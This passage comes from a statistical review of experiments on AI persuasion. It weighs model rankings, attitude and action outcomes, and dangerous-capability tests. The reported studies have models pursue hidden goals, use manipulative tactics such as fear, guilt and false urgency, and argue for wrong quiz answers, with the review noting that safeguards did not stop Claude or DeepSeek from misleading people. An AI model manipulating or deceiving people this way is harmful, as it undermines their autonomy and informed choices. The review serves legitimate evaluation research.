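Claude's lead does pass the corrected threshold when both issues are combined. Claude was also 3.2 points ahead on the minimum wage, in a separate group of participants. Its average lead of 3.4 points is at least 2.7 standard errors from zero, even without allowing for the shared placebo group.

The five-point answers give a clearer result. On immigration alone, Claude led Grok by 0.12 steps, or 2.7 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent, compared with 1.9 for the yes-or-no version. Converting the answers to yes or no therefore lost about as much precision as discarding half the participants. But Chen and colleagues committed to the yes-or-no outcome before collecting data, which is a good reason to give it priority. Switching to whichever scale favours a conclusion would be another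 uncorrected test.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the order of models with neighbouring ranks. Claude's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on immigration was 1.5 points, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 8,500 people per model.

Correcting for the number of tests matters less when differences are large. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't do so when they compared models with human experts, but the unconstrained models' smallest lead, 4.1 points over coached debaters, is five standard errors from zero and would pass any of these thresholds.

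### More participants can't replace more issues

The calculations so far apply only to the issues in the experiment. A claim that one model is more persuasive on policy in general also depends on which issues the researchers happened to choose. Suppose each model does better or worse than usual on particular issues, and these deviations have a standard deviation of τ. For n participants per model spread evenly over m issues,

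squared standard error of the difference = 2σ²/n + 2τ²/m

Adding participants reduces the first term but not the second. If τ is 2 points, the second term alone gives a standard error of 2 points with two issues and 0.9 points with ten. The table gives the total standard error when σ is 20.

| Issues | 1,570 participants per model | 15,700 participants per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
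| 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With two issues, recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the standard error. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7, which is impossible to reach with fewer than 16 issues, however many people participate.

The assumed τ of 2 points is plausible. In Chen and colleagues' November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Grok 4 had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across the four combinations of issue and side. Sampling error explains some of this variation, and the rest corresponds to a τ of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 points, though four combinations are too few to estimate τ well.

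These four leads also allow a simple test that treats issues as a sample. Claude's average lead over Grok was 6.8 points, with a standard error of 2.1 based on the variation between combinations, which puts it 3.3 standard errors from zero. The threshold for significance is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, because four values give only a rough estimate of the variation. With two values it would be 12.7. Claude's lead over Grok just reaches significance before any correction for comparing six pairs. Its average lead over GPT-5 was 2.9 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is easily compatible with no difference. Even this test makes significance too easy to reach, because the four combinations come from only two issues.

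Chen and colleagues argue that persuasive ability generalises across issues because the models ranked in a similar order on both issues. In November, after averaging the two sides, the order on both was Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok. If the four models were equally persuasive, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is some evidence that the models differ. But it covers only two issues, and we don't yet know how often the order would hold on others, such as healthcare or defence.

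Researchers with a fixed number of participants get the most precise ranking by spreading them over as many issues as possible. Writing and checking issues also takes work, however. If adding an issue costs as much as c conversations, the best number of participants per model on each issue is

(σ/τ) × √(c/2)

With σ at 20 and τ at 2, that is 10 people if an issue costs as much as two conversations, and 50 if it costs as much as 50. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* comes close to the first case. Its final experiment used 697 issues, so allowing for a different choice of issues would add only about 0.1 points to the standard error of a difference between models. But it had only six or seven people per model on each issue, too few to tell which model is better on a particular one.

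The same reasoning applies to prompts. A study that compares two models under two prompts has a sample of only two prompts, however many people took part. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues included a condition that drew on 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts, which makes the average much less dependent on any one wording.

### The number of human persuaders

Human persuaders are a sample too. If their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a baseline from two people has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, even if each of them holds a thousand conversations. With 56 people, the minimum is about 0.3 points.

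Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of a 0.7-point spread within a class is uncertain, because even a debater's average over 18 conversations has a standard error of almost 5 points. For the uncoached debaters, the fitted spread was zero, so the researchers used the 0.7-point estimate from all classes combined. A true spread of 2 points would be hard to rule out with these data.

A larger true spread in persuasiveness between people would barely affect the human baseline, but it would affect claims about exceptional individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a new persuader of any type tested in their first two experiments had less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the models. If the true spread among coached debaters were 2 points, the chance would be about 2%, and an organisation could find such people by testing enough candidates.

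Having only ten policies adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the number of persuaders does. The models' true lead over humans seems to vary between policies with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which adds a standard error of 0.5 points. The lead over coached debaters would still be about four standard errors from zero. It is easier to compare models with humans than to rank them against each other, because the gap is larger.

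### Interactions

A model-by-issue or model-by-prompt interaction is a difference between two differences. To find out whether Claude's lead over GPT depends on the prompt, researchers estimate the lead separately under each of two prompts, using half the participants for each, and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, and subtracting the two estimates multiplies it by √2 again. The change in the lead therefore has twice the standard error of the overall lead, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an overall lead of the same size.

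With σ at 20, detecting a 2-point overall lead requires 1,570 people per model, detecting a 2-point change in that lead between prompts requires 6,280, and detecting a 1-point change requires about 25,100. A study with barely enough participants to rank two models will usually miss a change as large as the lead itself, so failing to find one is not evidence that the ranking holds under other prompts.

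Chen and colleagues' experiments were able to detect an interaction between prompt and model because it was large. In August, the information prompt raised Claude's effect by 0.7 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 4.4. This difference of 5.1 points has a standard error of about 2.1 and would not be statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among six pairs of models. Stronger evidence comes from November, when the researchers repeated the comparison with new participants and the information prompt lowered GPT-5's effect too.

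Showing that two models swap ranks is even harder, because each lead has to be established separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly leads GPT-5 when arguing for in-state tuition, by 8.9 points. When arguing against it, Claude trails by 2.0 points, but that difference is within one standard error of zero, so its advantage may shrink without reversing.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The model that ranks first is usually good, but it is also more likely than the others to have been lucky. If four models were equally persuasive and each average had a standard error of 1.1 points, as on immigration in August, the winner's score would be too high by about 1.1 points on average, or 1.6 with eight models. A repeat of the experiment would therefore usually give the winner a lower score, even if the model had not changed.

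Shrinkage, which Hackenburg and colleagues applied to their estimates for individual human persuaders, corrects for this by moving every estimate towards the average:

shrunken effect = average + B × (effect − average)

B is the share of the variation between estimates that is real, calculated in the same way as I². If B is 1, the estimates don't change, and if it is 0, every model gets the average. For the four models on immigration, B is about 0.6. Claude's effect falls from 22.4 to 21.5 points and Grok's rises from 18.8 to 19.4, so the difference shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.1. These figures are rough because four models are too few to estimate B precisely.

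The same calculation applies to prompts. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, whose effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. A test of whether all eight were equal gave a χ² of 22.42 with 7 degrees of freedom (p = .002), so at least some of the differences were real. B is 1 − 7/22.42, or 0.69, which shrinks the best strategy's effect to about 22.5 points and raises the worst's to about 17.3. The test doesn't show which strategy is best, and the top strategy's 2.5-point lead over the second is less than twice its likely standard error.

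Another remedy is to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method, called cross-fitting, to select the 500 conversations behind their 15.9-point estimate. They trained a statistical model on some conversations to predict which conditions would be most persuasive in the rest. A conversation therefore couldn't be selected because of its own lucky result, which makes the estimate more trustworthy than the highest of many separate estimates.

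### Reporting uncertain ranks

A list from first to fourth doesn't show whether the models are far apart or nearly tied. Researchers can instead report how likely each model is to hold each rank. They draw a possible true effect for each model from a bell curve around its estimate, rank the draws, and repeat this thousands of times. The width of each curve should come from the error in that model's own average, because the placebo group's error shifts all the effects equally and can't change their order. For immigration in August, this method gives the following probabilities.

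| Model | Effect, in points | Probability of being best | Probability of being worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 82% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 1% | 43% |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | under 1% | 53% |

Claude is probably the most persuasive model, and GPT-4.1 and Grok are almost equally likely to rank last. Shrinking the estimates before calculating these probabilities lowers Claude's probability of being best to about 74%.

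These probabilities apply to one issue. If τ is 2 points, Claude's probability of being the most persuasive model falls from 82% on that issue to about 59% on policies in general. Including the minimum-wage results, where Claude also came first, would raise the 59%. Any published probability that a model is best should therefore state whether it refers to the issues tested or to a wider set.

### No significant difference is not equality

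A difference can fail to reach significance because two models are equally persuasive or because the study was too small. To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant in either direction. They then run two tests, each at the 5% level, of whether the true difference is above the negative margin and below the positive one. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

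For example, the difference between constrained models and coached debaters had a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points, which corresponds to a 90% interval of about −1.4 to 1.3. The two are therefore equivalent within a margin of 2 points but not within a margin of 1. A 2-point margin is reasonable because it is about half of the lead the models had before the researchers constrained them. But researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one just wide enough to show equivalence.

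Showing equality takes about as many people as showing a difference of the same size as the margin. For 80% power when the models are truly equal, the formula is

participants per model = 17.1 × σ² / margin²

With σ at 20, a 2-point margin takes about 1,710 people per model and a 1-point margin about 6,850.

By this standard, the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is far too small to show that its five models are equally persuasive. The hidden-persuasion condition had only about 80 people per model, so the 90% interval for the difference between two models extends about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate. Even two models with identical observed rates would fail an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Showing that two models were within 5 points of each other would have required about 1,650 people per model in that condition.

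## Experiments that measure both attitudes and actions

Most of the rankings above compare models by how much they change attitude ratings. Campaigns and charities usually want people to act, so an attitude ranking helps them choose a model only if the models and prompts that change attitudes most also produce the most action. Two large studies from 2026 measured both attitudes and actions in the same participants.

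### Real petitions and small donations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in Britain in September 2025 and March 2026. In total, 14,779 people took part, about 3,200 of them in both experiments. Each experiment used eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, on subjects such as voting reform, the treatment of pigs and child poverty, and each participant discussed one of them. The models were instructed to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

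In the first experiment, persuasion raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised the share of their bonus that participants gave to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 points, about 8 pence each. When participants could redirect money to another charity, persuasion raised the share who left it with the organisation by 11.3 points. Participants could also do a dull task, clicking the screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence a click. Persuasion added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. A model's measured effect on behaviour therefore depends on which behaviour researchers measure, and it may be small when the action takes effort.

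In the second experiment, the eight strategies mentioned earlier raised signing by 19.7 points on average. Five were psychological: stirring emotion, planning when and how to act, making gradually firmer commitments, appealing to people's sense of who they are, and imagining the regret of not acting. Two supplied information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action achieves. Claude used the latter when it raised more money than the canvassers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues described earlier. The eighth strategy let the model combine the other seven and raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Planning came next at 21.2, followed by commitments at 20.6, and information about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2.

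The new strategies explain only part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. Both experiments used the issue-information prompt, and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models or the change in petitions could explain that increase.

### Whether attitude effects predict signing

The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of prompt each, giving 15 persuasive conditions with a little over 400 people in each. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each condition's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, and the researchers concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

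These correlations measure only whether the conditions that did better on one outcome also did better on the other. They could be zero even if the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They also leave out the control group, so they don't reflect the fact that a persuasive conversation raised both support and signing compared with a neutral one.

For that purpose, 15 and 8 are very small samples. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

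z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(k − 3) for k conditions, and then to convert the limits back. The first correlation has a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 and the second has one of −0.60 to 0.79. To have 80% power, the experiments would have needed a correlation of about 0.67 with 15 conditions and 0.85 with eight. Pooling the two results gives 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. This is evidence against a very close relationship between the estimates, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

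Noise makes the problem worse. Each point in the correlation is an estimate, and random errors scatter the points, which usually pulls the correlation towards zero. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_attitude × R_signing)

R, the reliability of a set of estimates, is the share of their variation that is real (B in the shrinkage formula). If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for attitudes and 0.5 for signing, the observed correlation would average about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.38. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 52 conditions, compared with about 20 if there were no noise.

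Those reliabilities are plausible for the first experiment. In the second, the reliability of the signing effects was about 0.69, as calculated earlier. The attitude effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a much wider range than chance would produce with about 1,000 people per strategy, so their reliability was probably around 0.9. The first experiment had fewer than half as many people per condition. If its conditions truly differed as much in signing as the second experiment's strategies did, the reliability of its signing effects would be about 0.5.

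Dividing by the attenuation factor changes the estimated correlations very little, from 0.05 to 0.08 and from 0.18 to 0.23, because they were already close to zero. But it raises the upper limits of their intervals from 0.55 to about 0.87 and from 0.79 to about 1. The correlations alone therefore can't rule out that attitude effects predict signing well.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, and here they probably aren't, because both outcomes come from the same people. A condition that happens to get unusually agreeable participants will look better on support and on signing. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, examine how different kinds of error distort a correlation. Errors that move together add a second term:

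observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_attitude × R_signing) + e × √((1 − R_attitude) × (1 − R_signing))

Here e is the correlation between the errors. If e is 0.2 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the second term is 0.06, which is as large as the whole correlation in the first experiment. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) plots 96 real comparisons in which shared error exaggerated the correlation between effects on a short-term and a long-term measure, especially in smaller samples.

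Online platforms face a similar problem when they use clicks in the first week to predict whether people will still be using a service months later. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered lessons from experimenters at 15 platforms. They warn that shared error can make two sets of estimated effects appear related even when the treatments did nothing, and they discuss splitting the sample as a remedy. In the petition data, this would mean estimating the attitude effects from half the participants and the signing effects from the other half, which would make the errors independent but larger. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues also report that learning which short-term measures to trust takes a large and representative collection of experiments, which few platforms have. The petition experiments have only 23 conditions in total.

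### Information, learning and prior support

There is better evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. After the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they had learned something new. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each condition's average rating with that condition's effects.

| Correlation between | First experiment, 15 conditions | Second experiment, 8 strategies |
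|---|---|---|
| Attitude effect and signing effect | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Learning and attitude effect | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and signing effect | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Fifteen conditions are too few to measure a weak correlation but enough to distinguish 0.87 from −0.15. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives p below .001 for the first experiment and about .01 for the second. Noise in the signing effects also can't easily explain the difference. If learning were as closely related to signing as to attitudes, this noise would lower its correlation with signing in the first experiment only to about 0.7, which is above the upper end of the interval around −0.15 (0.39).

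People rated how much they had learned after the conversation, and someone whose view has just changed may infer that they must have learned something. The comparison between prompts avoids this problem because the software assigned prompts at random. In the first experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly generated persuasion prompts, but its effect on signing was about the same (12 points versus 13). In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but its effect on signing was about 4 points below the average of the other seven. That gap is roughly three standard errors, and the researchers had planned the comparison in advance.

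Some of the other strategies had no significant effect on attitudes, though each raised signing by more than 16 points. They would have looked ineffective in a test that measured only attitudes.

This evidence is more about prompts than models. The 15 conditions in the first experiment varied both, and a correlation across its five models alone would be almost uninformative, because an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.88 to 0.88. The model that changes the most minds could still be the one that gets the most signatures when all models have the same instruction.

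In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. Supporters in the first experiment had answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, so their ratings could hardly rise. But that ceiling doesn't explain why they were easier to persuade to sign, and a further check also suggested that it wasn't responsible for the pattern. Supporters may need a reason to act today rather than another fact about the issue, which would explain why planning and commitment worked better than information for signing. If so, the same prompt could rank high in a sample of opponents and low in a sample of supporters.

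### One model in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues show how much one model's results vary with the subject and the measure. They tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so their study can't be used to rank models. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India), with 10,101 people in total. About a third of participants in each domain turned over six cards with one-sided information, and the rest talked to the model for at least five turns.

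The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or getting the participant to put more money into a risky fund. In half the conversations, it was also explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it was told not to invent information or deceive anyone.

The study used two measures of belief change, depending on where participants began on a 0–100 scale. Among those who began neutral or on the model's side, the researchers counted people who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Among those who began on the other side, they counted people who crossed the midpoint. Participants then chose whether to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and whether to give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements.

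The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. A dagger marks a significant difference from the cards after correction for multiple tests.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Plain instruction | Manipulative instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55† | 56† |
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46† | 49† |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34 | 39† | 40† |
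| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17 | 42† | 49† |
| Finance: switched funds | 35 | 62† | 65† |
| Finance: willing to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60† | 62† |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58 | 50† | 59 |
| Health: switched supplements | 46 | 41 | 55† |
| Health: willing to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

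On policy, the model had larger effects than the cards on both belief measures and on willingness to sign, but not clearly on donations. Its effects on beliefs were largest in finance, where it also got more people to invest but hardly any more to see an adviser. In health, it had no detectable effect on either action. Whether changes in belief led people to commit in principle or to commit money therefore differed between domains.

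Some of the action measures also don't show that people did what the model recommended. In finance, participants could invest their bonus only in the mix of funds they had just chosen, whichever fund the model had recommended. A long conversation might have made them more confident in any choice. On policy, Akbulut and colleagues defined the outcome as signing a petition on the model's side, but offered each person a petition that matched their final view. The model could therefore raise the number of signatures just by persuading more people to agree with its position. If nobody who began neutral or in agreement turned against that position, these changes of view would account for about 4 of the 6.7 points by which the manipulative instruction beat the cards, and the rest would come from a greater willingness to sign among people who agreed with the model.

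### When the model did worse than the cards

In health, the model with the plain instruction strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did (50% versus 58%; odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.58 to 0.93). A written summary therefore worked better than a conversation here, unlike in the political experiments that compared the two.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics kept the model close to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation dull. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. With the plain instruction, they rated the model's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it most repetitive in health. The supplements and the funds in the finance experiments were both fictitious, so the model's lack of real evidence about the supplements may not explain why health differed from finance.

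The cards may be just as important. The health cards presented reviews from a focus group, such as one from a user who fell asleep within 15 minutes, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views. The health cards strengthened the preferences of 58% of people, and the finance cards only 17%. This gap greatly affects the comparison between domains. With the manipulative instruction, the odds ratio for a strengthened belief, relative to the cards, was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, but the percentage of people whose belief grew stronger was higher in health (59% versus 49%).

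In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) reports that the model was least effective on health topics. This is true relative to the cards, but every group received persuasive material, so the study can't show whether it is also true relative to no persuasion. Using the same neutral conversation as a control in every domain would show whether the model was weak on health or the health cards were strong.

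### India, Britain and the United States

The samples contained 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in principle and to give up money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

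These results show that people in the three countries behaved differently, but not that the model was more persuasive in one country than in another. For the country comparisons, Akbulut and colleagues combined the people who had talked to the model with those who had read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate in both groups, their donation rate would be higher even with the same model effect in every country. Policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country. To compare persuasive effects, researchers would have to calculate how much more persuasive the model was than the cards in each country, then test whether that amount differed between countries.

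### Manipulative tactics and their results

To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, blaming an out-group, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses under the manipulative instruction and 8.8% under the plain one. When another language model played the participant, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%, so simulated conversations are a poor substitute for real ones when measuring how often a model manipulates people.

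The manipulative instruction more than tripled the use of these tactics but did not significantly change the policy outcomes. With it, the share of people who switched sides was 3 percentage points higher, the share willing to sign was 1.5 points higher, and donations were barely higher. But the interval for switching sides runs from about −3 to 9 points, so a worthwhile gain is still possible.

The manipulative instruction mattered more in the other domains. It strengthened more people's preferences than the plain instruction, both in finance (49% versus 42%) and in health (59% versus 50%), and it got more people to switch supplements (55% versus 41%). All three differences were significant. The rate was at least slightly higher under the manipulative instruction on all 12 measures. Many of these measures come from the same people, so they aren't 12 separate confirmations, but the pattern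 suggests a small general advantage. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether the model manipulated more in health or whether the longer instruction simply made it a livelier conversation partner. Participants did rate it as more knowledgeable and engaging in health under the manipulative instruction.

According to King, Google DeepMind now has an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Counting tactics would be a much cheaper way to test a model than recruiting thousands of people, but one reason the study gives for caution is that the counts are uncertain. The model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Miscounting also makes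 any correlation between tactics and results look weaker, as noise does in the petition experiments.

The other reason is that different tactics were associated with different results. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic had a significant association with action. A total count would therefore combine tactics that might help with ones that might backfire. But the model chose its tactics during each conversation, and it may have used fear or guilt mainly when someone was resisting. To find out which tactics work, researchers would have to assign them at random, one at a time.

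## Separate tests of rapport, concealed goals and falsehood

Persuasion draws on several abilities, and some developers test them separately. They measure whether people like and trust a model, whether it can get people to act without revealing its aim, and whether it can convince them of something false. If developers run all the tests on the same models, they can see whether models that do well on one also tend to do well on the others.

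*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of open models, compares Gemma 2 27B, the largest in the family, with three Gemini models on four tasks of this kind, using participants from Prolific. All four models are long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the models' ranking changed from task to task.

### Four tasks for the same four models

| Task | What happened | Outcome | Comparison group |
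|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Offensive (rapport) | Participant and model played two friends catching up after a long time | Share of participants who agreed with statements about the model | None |
| Hidden Agenda (concealed goals) | Participants expected a chatbot that would help them learn, but the model had a secret aim | Share who opened a link, looked up a piece of information or ran some code | None |
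| Money Talks (donations) | The model asked participants to give part of a £20 bonus to charity | Average amount they said they would give | People who decided without talking to a chatbot |
| Web of Lies (true and false beliefs) | Short conversations about simple factual questions, half of them arguing for the wrong answer | Change in belief | Human persuaders |

Only Money Talks has a control group without persuasion, and only Web of Lies has a human baseline, so the other scores are harder to interpret. In Hidden Agenda, 34% of participants opened a link for Gemma 2, but some might have opened any link in a paid study. The researchers think every model had some success probably because participants trusted the setting.

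The next table gives the results in per cent, apart from the donations.

| Outcome | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt a personal connection | 65 | 69 | 82 | 80 |
| Would speak to it again | 53 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Funny | 32 | 38 | 69 | 60 |
| Interesting | 68 | 65 | 81 | 81 |
| Kind | 78 | 86 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy | 66 | 63 | 69 | 65 |
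| Good listener | 81 | 74 | 90 | 83 |
| Opened a link | 43 | 18 | 36 | 34 |
| Looked up information | 4 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Ran code | 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Moved towards a true answer | 22 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Moved towards a false answer | 9 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The last two rows have 95% margins of 4 to 5 points. Human persuaders moved people by 20 towards true answers and 23 towards false ones, with margins of 13 and 14. (The original prints movement towards a false answer as a negative number. It also describes these figures both as an average shift and as the share of participants who shifted, so the unit is uncertain.)

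Gemma 2 beat both Gemini 1.0 models on almost every rapport question, but it did not differ significantly from the Gemini models on concealed goals or donations. It had the lowest score of the four models for false beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest average on rapport but the highest score for false beliefs.

The models' ranking also changed within a single task. Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded the most people to open a link and the fewest to look up information or run code, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded the fewest to open a link and the most to look up information. The ranking from a concealed-goal test with only one of these actions would have depended heavily on which action it used.

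### Which differences the tests could detect

*Gemma 2* gives a sample of 100 participants for Charm Offensive and Web of Lies without stating whether that is per model, but the percentages suggest that it is. Gemini 1.0 Pro has results of 65% and 66%. If everyone answered every question, two results that close together require more than 50 respondents. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2, so the researchers can't have divided 100 people among the four models.

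With 100 people per model and an outcome near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 20 points or more. For an outcome near 10%, such as the share of people who run code, that threshold is about 12 points. If one model got 10% of people to run code and another got 20%, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

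By this standard, some of Gemma 2's lead on rapport is clear. It scored 28 points higher than Gemini 1.0 Pro on being funny (4.1 standard errors) and 22 points higher on whether people would speak to it again (3.3 standard errors). On trustworthiness, however, all four models were within 6 points of each other, less than one standard error. People may not trust a model they find charming, and trust seems more relevant than charm when a model asks someone to do something.

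*Gemma 2* gives no sample size for Hidden Agenda. If it was also 100 per model, the two Gemini 1.0 models differed by 4.0 standard errors on opening links and by 3.2 in the opposite direction on looking up information, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 2 differed most from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it led by 16 points on links. That lead would be 2.6 standard errors, just short of the significance threshold corrected for comparing four models. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good at this task.

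In Money Talks, the average donations in the five groups ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, with margins of error of £0.70 to £1.07. If two groups each had a margin of £1, their true averages would have to differ by about £2, a tenth of the £20 bonus, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Money Talks would easily have detected an effect as large as Claude's in the 2026 fundraising experiment (21.3% of the bonus) but would usually have missed one the size of the canvassers' (6.6%). However, people may treat £20 differently from the £1 bonus in that experiment.

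Web of Lies had enough data to separate some of the models. Gemini 1.0 Pro led Gemma 2 on false beliefs by 10 points, or about 3.5 standard errors. Gemma 2 was also clearly less persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for a false answer, by 24 points. The human baseline's margins of error are about three times as wide as the models', so it probably comes from around a tenth as many conversations. On true answers, Gemma 2 trailed the humans by 2 points, but the real difference could be anywhere from about 16 points behind to 12 ahead.

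Later experiments are larger but haven't repeated the full comparison. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation tested only one model, and the bookshop experiment had too few people per model to rank the five it tested.

### Right and wrong answers to a quiz

A larger experiment with a newer model contradicts Web of Lies, which suggests that models are persuasive when they argue for the truth but have almost no effect when they argue against it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders, using 1,242 people from Prolific. The experiment is the current version of the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in the meta-analysis described earlier.

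Of the 888 people who took the quiz, 354 chatted with Claude, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 180 worked alone. Each answered ten two-choice questions drawn from general knowledge, trick questions and forecasts. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

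In a second experiment, the researchers used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese developer, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Some participants worked alone, but there were no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared.

| Persuader | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right (%) | Chose it when it was wrong (%) | Change in accuracy when right, in points | Change in accuracy when wrong, in points |
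|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 45.7 | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Humans | 85.1 | 35.4 | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9 | 34.7 | +8.3 | −17.5 |
| Humans, shared question types only | 89.8 | 28.2 | no matching control group | no matching control group |

The changes in accuracy are relative to people who worked alone in the same experiment. (Accuracy doesn't simply mirror the first two columns. On forecasts, for example, nobody knew the answer, so a persuader could argue sincerely for one that turned out to be wrong.)

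Claude beat the humans by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers (interval 0.8 to 6.1) and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones (5.9 to 14.8). DeepSeek beat them by 2.1 points for right answers, which could easily be chance, and by a significant 6.5 for wrong ones. The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific workers, though paid for success, so they are closer to the random laypeople in the 2026 experiments than to the debaters.

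Relative to the room for change, truth was easier to argue for than falsehood in the first experiment, as in Web of Lies. People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so accuracy could rise by at most 29.8 points but could fall by 70.2. Claude's gain was 41% of the available room and its loss was 22%, well ahead of the human persuaders' 26% and 11%. The results therefore don't show that these models are better at deceiving people than at informing them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest choosing questions that people answer correctly about half the time.

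Several differences could explain why Claude misled people when the models in Web of Lies mostly didn't. Claude was newer, and the instructions and questions were different. Safety training can also make a model hold back when arguing for false answers, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Liu and colleagues note that safeguards didn't prevent Claude or DeepSeek from misleading people.

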